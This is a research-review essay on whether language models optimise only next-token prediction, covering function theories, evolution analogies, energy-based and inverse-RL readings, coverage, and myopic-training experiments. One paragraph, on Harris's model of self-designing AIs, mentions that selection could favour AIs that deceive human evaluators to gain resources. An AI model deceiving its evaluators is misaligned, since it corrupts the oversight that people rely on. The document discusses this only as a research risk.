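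Applied to pretraining, the theory supports much of the narrow view. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein say that the function of a configuration of weights comes from its role in minimising the loss. They add that tracking the world can be a means to that end, since some grasp of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is next-token prediction, from its ultimate functions, which are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting. On their account, when human raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the ultimate function of producing true statements. More tentatively, they suggest that pretraining on records of games could give a model the function of predicting legal moves, if learning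 the rules is the most efficient way to reduce its errors.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. People also use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem not to have changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so it is still a water displacer that happens to lubricate. Grzankowski and his colleagues conclude that language models resemble Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

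By the same standard, a model that has only been through pretraining looks more like WD-40. People can get it to answer questions, but nobody has adjusted it for that. The exception is a model whose developers chose its pretraining text to make it better at something, such as programming. They have reworked the product for a new use, even though the loss never changed.

It is less clear whether training is the right sort of selection. On a beach, hard rocks outlast soft ones, but withstanding erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness. Garson excludes such cases by requiring a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics replied that rocks grinding together in a tumbler also meet this requirement, and he accepts that the theory needs revising. Several versions of a model competing for one release fit his requirement well. A single network under training has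 no rivals, unless we count the patterns inside it as competing for influence. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws on an account by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. His account avoids the difficulty because it allows learning from feedback to establish what counts as success without a population.

On Garson's view, two selection processes can also give one trait conflicting functions. Evolution shaped the brain's reward system to make people pursue food and sex, but learning within one lifetime can give it the function of making them pursue cocaine. Likewise, training a language model to predict what people write could give it one function, and training it to please raters could give it another. If so, asking which loop sets the objective wrongly assumes that there is only one.

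### Genes, tokens and levels of selection

Grzankowski and colleagues draw a second argument from a dispute in biology. On the "gene's eye view", selection acts only on genes, and bodies are what genes build. The philosopher David Hull replied that evolution needs both replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which interact with their environment and so determine which replicators succeed. Grzankowski and colleagues compare tokens to genes and sentences to organisms. A model assembles a paragraph by next-token prediction, but in their view this method doesn't capture all of the paragraph's structure.

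They support the comparison with a formal link between reinforcement learning and natural selection. In a simple learner, each success adds weight to the response that produced it. Now read the weights as shares of a population and the rewards as fitness. In a standard model of selection, if response $i$ has share $x_i$ and fitness $f_i$, its share in the next generation is

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}.$$

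If two responses start at 50% each and have fitnesses of 3 and 1, their shares move to 75% and 25%, then to 90% and 10%. The formula is the same whether the responses are animals or habits.

The link holds for reinforcement learning, but the paper extends it to next-token training, where it fits less well. A simple reinforcement learner tries a response and learns from the result. In pretraining, the loss raises the true token's score and lowers the scores of all the others at once, whether or not the model would have chosen any of them.

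The gene comparison also needs a conflict between levels. Biologists gave up a purely genetic view partly because of selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that spread copies of themselves while damaging the genome they belong to. Selection then favors opposite outcomes at the two levels, and biologists need both to explain the result. In pretraining on fixed text, the loss on the whole text is the sum of the token losses, so the two can't conflict. A conflict becomes possible when an outer loop uses a different measure, such as programming ability. Training on forum posts might then improve next-token loss on web text but make the finished model a worse programmer.

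Their simplest example has the same problem. One model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. The training text explains why only the second can describe how to whisk eggs, and the narrow view includes that text, though next-token prediction alone can't account for the difference. A longer loop matters when we ask why someone chose the text.

### Testing the comparison with evolution

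Alexander and the three philosophers all rely on evolution, but it fits the strong claim poorly. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expanded on the phrase in his essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Taste buds once led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. Now they lead people to ice cream. A person who deliberately tried to spread her genes would never eat a cookie unless she were starving, but people eat cookies because evolution gave them a liking for such foods without giving them the goal of spreading their genes.

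The analogy therefore supports the idea that a system can contain much more than the criterion that shaped it, but not that the system pursues that criterion. If anything, it is evidence that the system doesn't. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, extends the point to next-word prediction, arguing that a learned goal has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. By this reasoning, an outer loop could give a model long-run aims, as the strong claim requires, but those aims need not be the company's.

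The comparison has other limits. Alexander admits that his own version is "slightly off" because it compares reproduction, the outer criterion for humans, with next-token prediction, the inner criterion for AI. The right counterpart to reproduction is the companies' profit. Patel also observes that evolution produced creatures that learn from reward and can also imitate, whereas developers first build an imitator and then train it with rewards. Finally, mutations are random, while gradient descent moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein call this the crucial disanalogy, though they think it doesn't affect whether weights can have functions.

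Selection among trained models is much weaker than evolution, which had thousands of generations to shape a taste bud. A company that trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the best has applied at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits of selection, while the inner loop has corrected trillions of predictions. That is too little selection to build a complicated new motive from nothing, but it can favor one motive that the inner loop has already produced over another. The choice of data has far more influence, because a one-bit choice between two collections of text can alter every update that follows.

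### Origin and objective

One objection to all these loops is that they explain where a behaviour came from, not what training optimises. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction with a screwdriver. Its designer had screws in mind, but no part of the screwdriver contains that purpose, and it won't reshape itself to fit a different screw. If developers kept a model because it passed their programming tests, that doesn't mean its weights contain a wish to pass them.

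This is correct as a warning about learned goals. Garson raises a related doubt about whether selection explains the traits of individuals. Selection explains why zebras in general have stripes, since stripes deterred biting flies and striped zebras left more offspring. But he suspects it doesn't explain why one particular zebra has them, which depends on how that animal inherited its genes and developed. Likewise, choosing the best of twenty models explains why the released model has a habit that most of the others lacked, but only that model's own training explains how it acquired the habit.

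"What training optimises" can also refer to the process a team uses to develop its models, including how it chooses training text. Suppose a team uses programming tests to choose its training text each month, then replaces them with readers' ratings of essays, and the chosen text shifts from code towards essays. The text changed because the criterion did, while the loss function stayed the same. It seems reasonable to say that the team's process optimises whatever the team measures, even though each training run minimises next-token loss.

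A loop does not pass this test just because someone runs it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models the longest loop, in which AIs design their successors and humans decide how many resources each design receives. He calls the quantity that determines those resources fitness, and finds that it need not rise over time. It concentrates on the highest reachable value only under further assumptions, including an upper limit on fitness. Even then, the process favours whatever earns resources, which may differ from what people wanted. If an AI gains fitness from deceiving human evaluators as well as from real ability, selection in the model favours both. Harris suggests that allocating resources by purely objective criteria could reduce this risk.

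## Does scoring tokens amount to scoring whole texts?

Both sides of the dispute accept that the token losses of a text add up to a loss on the whole text, but they disagree about how much follows from this.

### From tokens to texts

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$p_\theta(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

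The four probabilities in the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", multiply to 0.00004, so the model would open a text with those words about once in 25,000 attempts. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the four token losses add up to minus the logarithm of 0.00004, which is 10.13. The gradient of a sum is also the sum of the gradients, so scoring whole sentences by their log-probability would give the same updates as scoring each token and adding the losses.

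Now take the average over real texts. Write $P(x)$ for the true probability of a text $x$. The average loss on a whole text splits in the same way as the loss on a single token did:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\ln p_\theta(x)] = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{p_\theta(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the texts are, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the true ones. Any change that lowers the average next-token loss on real text lowers this divergence by the same total amount.

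Researchers usually report the loss per token, which can make large differences between whole texts look small. Suppose a model is perfect except for a 1% chance of writing gibberish at each token. It gives every true token 99% of the correct probability, which adds 0.01 nats to the loss per token. Over 1,000 tokens the added loss is 10 nats, and only about one in 23,000 of the model's texts of that length contains no gibberish.

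Log-probability is also only one way to score a text. It measures the probability the model assigns to existing texts. A teacher marking an essay the model wrote, or a program testing code the model wrote, gives a different kind of score, which the identity doesn't cover.

### What a token's score has to anticipate

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show that next-token predictors and energy-based models can be converted exactly into each other. An energy-based model gives each complete text a total reward $R$, and the text's probability is proportional to $e^R$. (Energy is the reward with its sign reversed.) The conversion is exact even though an energy-based model scores finished texts, and so seems to look ahead, while a next-token predictor uses only the preceding tokens.

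A two-step tree with invented rewards is enough to show how. The first token is A or B, and the second is C or D.

| Text | Reward for first token | Reward for second token | $e^{\text{total}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 1 | 0 | 2.72 | 10.2% |
| A D | 1 | 0 | 2.72 | 10.2% |
| B C | 0 | 3 | 20.09 | 75.7% |
| B D | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.8% |

A has the higher immediate reward, and a predictor that considered nothing else would give A a probability of 73%. But about 80% of texts begin with B, because the most rewarding text does. To get this figure from the rewards, add up the weights of all texts that begin with a token $a$. If $r(a)$ is the reward for $a$ and $r(c\mid a)$ the reward for following it with $c$, the sum is

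$$\sum_c e^{r(a)+r(c\mid a)} = e^{r(a)+V(a)}, \qquad V(a)=\ln\sum_c e^{r(c\mid a)}.$$

The correct score for a token is therefore its immediate reward plus $V$, the "soft value" of everything that could follow. Here $V$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, after A and $\ln(e^3+1)$, or 3.05, after B. The scores are 1.69 for A and 3.05 for B, which softmax turns into probabilities of 20% and 80%.

The soft value after B is slightly more than 3, the reward of the best continuation, because the other continuation counts too. After A, both continuations have a reward of zero, but the soft value is still 0.69 because there are two of them. A token with many good continuations scores higher than one with a single continuation of the same quality.

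For longer texts, the same calculation starts at the last token and works backwards. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule the soft Bellman equation, and use it to describe an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Blondel and colleagues derive it from the chain rule alone. They conclude that the best possible next-token predictor is also the best possible energy-based model of the same texts, so teacher forcing has no disadvantage at the optimum.

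Blondel and colleagues tested this with small vocabularies and short texts, so that they could compute everything exactly. One transformer scored each text as a whole, while another predicted it token by token. Both reached the same loss, and their loss curves stayed close throughout training. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing for failures on planning tasks. Blondel and colleagues use their result to argue instead that the objective is sound but its minimum is hard to reach.

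The mathematics correctly describes the score but doesn't explain how a model finds it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to continue a text for 20 tokens. Pretraining never adds them up, and doesn't need to, because people have already written the texts. In the example, a program that only counted first tokens would find B in 80% of the texts and predict it correctly without considering what comes next.

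Counting fails in contexts that rarely or never occur in the training text, where a model has to work out from the preceding tokens alone how the text could continue. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard. Their proof assumes that the model can set its score in every context separately, and it leaves out errors from a limited network or an unfinished training run. They do show that if no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, the divergence over texts of up to $T$ tokens is at most $2T\varepsilon$. For an error of 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 20 nats.

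Nor does the soft value change the earlier result about steering: a model that gave B more than 80% would have a higher loss.

In post-training, by contrast, developers supply the reward and the model writes the text. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal result multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by $e^R$, where $R$ is its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the earlier model starts with A 80% of the time and B 20%, and reaches a correct answer in 10% of cases after A and 90% after B. With a reward of 3 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the weights are $0.8\,(0.1e^3+0.9)=2.33$ for A and $0.2\,(0.9e^3+0.1)=3.64$ for B. The probability of B rises from 20% to 61%, even though the reward comes only at the end. Here scoring the whole answer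 does change the score of an early token, and counting tokens in the old text would not give the new score.

### Reading a reward out of a predictor

If every predictor corresponds to a reward, next-token training may implicitly learn what the writers of its texts were trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from someone's behaviour, assuming the behaviour was good at earning it. Behaviour cloning is a simpler method that copies what the person did in each situation. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classes both pretraining and instruction tuning as behaviour cloning.

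Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that the two methods coincide. They prove that the scores of a model trained on next-token prediction solve a standard problem in inverse reinforcement learning. From these scores they calculate what they call the endogenous reward. For a token $a$ in context $s$, and leaving out a scaling constant, it is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln p_\theta(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s,a),$$

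where $V(s)$ is the soft value before the token and $V(s,a)$ the soft value after it. Over a whole answer, each soft value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so nearly all of them cancel. What remains is the log-probability of the answer plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Given two answers to the same prompt, the endogenous reward therefore favours the one that the model finds more probable.

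On RM-Bench, which asks reward models to pick the better of two answers, this simple rule was right 70.2% of the time, while the best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%. Its accuracy was 91.2% on safety questions but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, compared with about 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train a mathematical model with reinforcement learning, and the model's average score over five tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%.

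The RM-Bench result is weak evidence about pretraining because the model tested, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been through post-training, where people made good answers more probable by training it on examples of them. Li and colleagues warn that a model could reward itself for false or harmful answers that it tends to produce. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about reasoning in *LC-ERD*, where the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically.

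A deeper problem is that the predictions don't determine the reward. In the two-step tree, the following rewards all produce the same four texts with the same probabilities.

| How the reward is divided | Reward for A | Soft value after A | Reward for B | Soft value after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 3.05 |
| All on the second token | 0 | 1.69 | 0 | 3.05 |
| Log-probability of each token | −1.58 | 0 | −0.23 | 0 |

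In the second row, the score of the first token consists entirely of lookahead. In the third row, there is no lookahead, because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. No experiment on the predictions could favour one row over another. Li and colleagues accept that many rewards explain the same behaviour, and that even perfect knowledge of the behaviour wouldn't reveal the true reward.

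Work at Google DeepMind shows what it takes to narrow the choice. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote a method of inverse reinforcement learning as the next-token loss plus an extra term:

$$-\ln p_\theta(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\big(V(s)+\ln p_\theta(a\mid s)-\gamma V(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The bracket is the endogenous reward, apart from the discount factor $\gamma$, which gives later tokens less weight. When $\lambda$ is zero, this is ordinary next-token training, and the bracket can take almost any value, because adding 5 to all the scores in one context raises $V$ there by 5 but doesn't change the predictions or the loss. When $\lambda$ is positive, the scores in one context have to fit those in the next.

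When Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks such as summarization and school mathematics, the extra term gave equal or slightly better results and more varied answers. Ordinary next-token training is therefore equivalent only to a form of inverse reinforcement learning that leaves the reward almost unconstrained.

As with one-token episodes, matching the text and maximising a reward lead to different behaviour. The best predictor of the tree writes "B C" 76% of the time, while an agent that maximised only total reward would write it every time. The predictor maximises something only if we add the bonus for unpredictability, and with that bonus, any set of probabilities maximises something. The tutorial *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes classifiers, image generators and planning systems as energy-based models too. This description is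 useful for designing new methods, but it fits too many systems to show that language models in particular have a long-range objective.

### Whether good answers turn up

Coverage is a better candidate for a whole-text quantity that next-token training improves without mentioning it. Developers often draw many answers from a model and keep the best, which works only if a good answer turns up among them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this by how often a model badly underrates a real answer. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with true probability $P(y\mid x)$ and model probability $\hat p(y\mid x)$, they define

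$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where the answers come from the true distribution. Despite the name, lower is better: $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the uncovered share, the fraction of real answers that get at most $1/N$ of the probability they should. Chen and colleagues prove that success with about $N$ attempts depends on this share.

The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that same ratio, whereas the uncovered share counts how often the ratio is very large. A low divergence guarantees a small uncovered share, but the guarantee is weak:

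$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\text{divergence}}{\ln (N/e)}.$$

With a divergence of 10 nats, it would take nearly $10^{44}$ attempts to guarantee that no more than 10% of answers go uncovered.

The divergence usually grows with the length of the text because it sums a contribution from every token. Suppose one prompt in a hundred is about something the model never learned, and the model loses one nat per token on those answers but is perfect on all others. The divergence is then 1 nat for answers of 100 tokens and 100 nats for answers of 10,000 tokens. But for $N=1{,}000$ the uncovered share is 1% at both lengths, since each answer counts only once, however much the model underestimates its probability.

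Chen and colleagues give an even simpler example with a biased coin that lands heads once in 1,000 flips on average. If the training data consist of 100 flips, there is a 90% chance that they contain no heads. The best-fitting model then gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite because heads can occur. Yet the uncovered share is only 0.1%, the true frequency of heads. With many thousands of flips, the estimate would almost certainly be at least half the true rate, and the uncovered share would be zero even for $N=2$.

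The main theorem extends this to text. If a model gives a training answer only $1/N$ of its true probability, it loses $\ln N$ nats on that answer compared with the true distribution. A model that does this often can't have the best total score, so the best-scoring model must cover most answers. The resulting limit on the share of uncovered answers doesn't depend directly on length, and part of it shrinks as $N$ grows.

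To test the theory, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to find paths between points in a graph, a task for which they knew the true probabilities. The divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to the length of the problem, while the uncovered share stayed about the same. During a training run, the divergence kept falling, but the uncovered share sometimes rose again. The two measures predicted success about equally well with few attempts, but the uncovered share predicted it better with many.

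This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the model with the best score on the training data and doesn't guarantee improvement at every step. The update rule also matters, even when the loss function is the same. For a simple class of models, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can leave a larger share uncovered as texts get longer, and that limiting the size of each update removes this dependence on length.

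Coverage might count as a higher-order objective, since it doesn't appear in the loss but the best-scoring models tend to have it. A defender of the narrow view can instead treat it as a consequence of next-token prediction, because the proof derives it from the logarithmic loss. Choosing which saved version of a model to keep adds an outer loop. Chen and colleagues held a tournament in which a version did badly if a rival gave many of the test answers at least $N$ times more probability. The winner found correct paths more often in repeated attempts than the version with the lowest divergence. Selecting by tournament and selecting by lowest divergence can therefore pick different versions from the same training run.

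Good coverage of the training text is useful only if that text contains good answers. Coverage also treats two wordings of a correct answer as separate texts, so a model can give one of them a low probability and still solve the problem.

### When no available model fits the text

The coverage theorem assumes that some setting of the weights would reproduce the true distribution. No real network is likely to do this for everything people write, and its small errors can build up during generation, because it continues from text that contains its earlier mistakes. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, have speculated that this buildup is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

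*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer depends on whether the model can represent the true distribution. If it can, more training data reduces the error over whole texts at a rate that doesn't depend on their length, so teacher forcing doesn't by itself cause errors to grow with length. If it can't, next-token training can pick a model whose errors grow with length even though a much better one is available.

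A hypothetical choice between two models shows why. The first is perfect on 99% of prompts but very bad on the rest, where it loses 2 nats per token. The second is the earlier model, which has a 1% chance of producing gibberish at every token.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss per token | 0.02 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Good texts of 1,000 tokens | 99% | 0.004% |
| Uncovered share for $N=1{,}000$ | 1% | 100% |

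Next-token training favors the second model because its average loss is lower, but almost anyone who wanted 1,000-token answers would prefer the first. The identity between token scores and text scores still holds here, and the second model also has the lower divergence over whole texts, at 10 nats against 20. Training and readers favor different models because log-probability penalizes a few disastrous texts more than a small flaw in every text.

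Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions over whole texts and, unlike the divergence, has a maximum. They construct cases in which the best available model has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, but next-token training picks one whose error is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^2H$ for texts of $H$ tokens, until it nears the maximum. Changing the token loss doesn't avoid the problem in general. They prove that any method that fits the tokens one position after another can end up with an error proportional to $H$ times the best achievable. The proof uses models with separate weights for each position, unlike a transformer, which shares weights across positions. It also uses a case where the best achievable error is exponentially small. It doesn't establish how much this growth in error affects real language models.

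The training data contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse a method that compares models by the probabilities they give to whole texts, and limits how much any one text can count. It would choose the first of the two models above. In theory, its error stays within a constant factor of the best achievable, however long the texts are. But the method has to compare every candidate model with every other, which is impractical for a large network. For one simple class of models, Rohatgi and colleagues show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can come close to this guarantee.

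Scoring tokens thus amounts to scoring whole texts by their log-probability, and a different model can be best under another score for whole texts. Models can be trained on such a score, but without exact guarantees. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) had a model write continuations and trained it to make their statistical features match those of real continuations. In their experiments, the method matched the accuracy of reinforcement learning with checkable answers without needing a reward, and it improved the model's perplexity.

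## Do later tokens shape the computation at earlier ones?

A text's training loss is the sum of the losses at its tokens, but the computations behind those losses overlap. When a transformer predicts "chocolate", it reuses its work on "I" and "really". The way the network processes those two words is therefore shaped by the loss on "chocolate" as well as by the losses on the predictions made at those words.

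### How credit reaches earlier tokens

At each token the network computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer and then uses to make its prediction. In every layer, an operation called attention lets the state at one token use information from the states at earlier tokens. Teacher forcing fixes the words of the text but not these states, so training can change the state at "I" to make it more useful at "like".

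To see which loss changes what, imagine that the network had a separate copy of its weights at each position. Write $\theta_i$ for the copy at position $i$ and $\ell_i$ for the loss on that position's prediction. A loss can depend only on the copies at its own position and at earlier ones. Since the copies are really the same weights, the full gradient adds up all their contributions:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big[\underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i}_{\text{own prediction}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j}_{\text{later predictions}}\Big].$$

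For three positions of the example, the terms form a triangle.

| Where the computation happens | Loss on "really" | Loss on "like" | Loss on "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At "I" | own | later | later |
| At "really" | none | own | later |
| At "like" | none | none | own |

The terms marked "later" lie off the diagonal, so researchers call them off-diagonal terms. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, and a text with 4,096 predictions has more than eight million off-diagonal ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured both parts of the gradient in saved versions of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. The own-prediction part was consistently larger than all the later-prediction terms combined, even though the later-prediction terms are far more numerous.

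### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Suppose a text begins "The Eiffel Tower" and the next word is almost certainly "is". Recalling that the tower is in Paris doesn't help predict "is", but it may help ten words later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) cites evidence that language models look up such facts as soon as the name appears. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching if the network does it only to help predict later tokens.

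The competing explanation is "breadcrumbs", in which later predictions reuse information that the network already needed for an earlier one. To predict "is" and not "are", for example, the network has to register that the subject is singular, and it may use that information much later to choose "its" over "their". In that case, the network would have learned to compute the information even without the off-diagonal terms.

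To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms. In this "myopic" training, each position still reads the states at earlier positions, but the gradient calculation treats those states as constants. The network can therefore learn to use information from earlier positions, but the loss at later positions doesn't train it to put useful information there.

Formally, a set of weights $\tilde\theta$ is myopic if

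$$\tilde\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i}\ell_i(\tilde\theta,\dots,\tilde\theta,\theta).$$

The last slot holds the weights used for the current token, and the other slots hold the weights that computed the past. A model is myopic if, given that past, no other weights would do better on the current tokens. The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best model overall. Wu and colleagues prove that training without the off-diagonal terms produces a myopic model, but the proof assumes a loss surface with a single lowest point, which real networks don't have. Their experiments therefore only estimate the gap.

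### A task that requires preparation

The first experiment used an artificial task in which pre-caching should matter a great deal. At each of 64 positions, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is on with probability $p$. If the switch is off, the right answer is $x_n$ itself. If it is on, the answer depends on the ten numbers before it:

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)\,x_n.$$

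The sine of $10x_n$ is useful only at positions after $n$. A two-layer transformer can compute each sine as its number arrives, store it, and add up ten stored sines in the second layer when the switch is on. Without stored sines, it has to compute all ten in a single layer, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

| Loss after | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
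| Ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

Wu and colleagues divided each loss by $p$, because the sum of sines comes up less often when $p$ is small. At $p=0.3$, the myopic model's loss was more than 300 times higher. At $p=1$, the myopic model did no better than a program that always outputs zero.

They also checked how the ordinary model solved the task. After the first layer, a linear readout could recover the current sine from the state but none of the earlier ones. After the second layer, it could recover all ten, as expected if the model used the storing strategy. The model learned this solution even at $p=0.01$, where there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten answers will use a given sine.

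A less contrived task, multiplication, gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the myopic one 26%. In another test, they padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros. Longer padding improved the ordinary network's accuracy, presumably because it used the extra positions for intermediate steps, but reduced the myopic network's. On two five-digit numbers, the myopic network's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% when padding doubled their length to ten digits.

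### The gap on ordinary text

The difference was far smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model from scratch on 4.6 million web passages, each cut to 64 tokens.

| Model | Next-token loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 | 26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 | 206 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 1.93 nats (94%) of that reduction without any training signal to prepare for later tokens. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of the ordinary model's gain from earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues also compared the two models position by position. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but it fell behind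 as the number of earlier tokens grew.

The "locally myopic" model provides an estimate of how much accuracy the ordinary model loses on the current token by preparing for later ones. It reads the ordinary model's frozen internal states at all earlier positions and learns only to predict the current token, so it benefits from any preparation in those states without having to prepare anything itself. Its advantage over the ordinary model, 0.02 nats, is the estimated loss. The myopia gap alone can't establish that this loss is small, because the gap could also be small if preparation made current predictions much worse and improved later ones by only slightly more.

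Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Among models with at least 70 million weights, the gap grew with size. They concluded that breadcrumbs are the better explanation for small models but that pre-caching becomes more important with scale.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, which left few later tokens for pre-caching to help, while current models handle texts thousands of times longer. The Pythia runs also started from ordinary pretrained models, since 10 million short passages were too few to train the larger ones from scratch. The myopic versions began with whatever pre-caching the original training had produced and may have kept some of it, which would make the gap look too small. But they also had to adapt to a new training rule, while the ordinary versions did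 not, which would make the gap look too large. Either effect could vary with model size, so the upward trend is suggestive at best.

Some earlier, informal runs suggest the same thing. janus reports training four ordinary and four myopic transformers, with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The myopic models did worse, with a minimal gap at the smallest size that grew as the models got larger. The training settings were tuned separately for each design, so settings chosen for the ordinary models are less likely to explain the gap. But janus published no figures and warned readers not to treat the runs as strong evidence.

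### Later tests on small models

The 2.8-billion-weight Pythia run still appears to be the largest public test of myopic training, though it is tiny by current standards. The most recent repetition, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), used even smaller models, four-layer transformers trained on simple children's stories. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29.

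That gap of 0.76 nats is six times GPT-2's, even though the network is much smaller, so size can't be the only factor. The text and the number of layers may matter too. Training lasted only 1,000 updates, so part of the gap may arise because myopic models learn more slowly, not because they end up worse. Linear readouts recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model, but pre-caching contributed more to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token comes.

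Rofin and colleagues identify another way later tokens can affect earlier computation, which they call circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so if a computation helps at position 50, training strengthens it and the network carries it out at position 5 as well. This doesn't require gradients to flow back through attention, so myopic training doesn't remove it. A computation that looks useless where it occurs is therefore not proof of pre-caching.

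But circuit sharing can't always substitute for pre-caching. In one of their tasks, the network reads ten random letters and then must produce the letter that most often followed "A". A good method uses two steps of attention. The first records at each letter whether the previous one was "A", and the second collects these records. The records don't help predict the random letters, so myopic training doesn't reward making them. Ordinary networks got the first answer right 99% of the time and myopic ones 76%. When the task was to find the most common letter, which takes one step of attention, both got 100%.

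Both mechanisms seem to operate in a transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the record of a game. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, though they may matter later. The network still represented those squares, but less accurately than the others. When the researchers traced these representations back through training, they found that later moves and shared weights had contributed to them, while the loss on the immediate next move had contributed nothing measurable.

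Rofin and colleagues could examine a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, only after it had been trained. They switched off one internal feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. A feature for the article "An" affected almost only the next prediction. A feature for class and method definitions in code had nearly all its effect on later predictions. They then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the network's internal state. The map relied less on features with mostly delayed effects than on features with immediate ones, which they take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is strong evidence about predicting particular future words, but this kind of test would tend to miss features that prepare for later predictions without indicating any particular word. A feature that marks a block of code as still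 open is one example.

### Competition for limited capacity

According to janus, a model will sacrifice accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later tokens. When a reader asked whether this would happen even with infinite capacity, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld said no: "I think it's all about capacity constraints."

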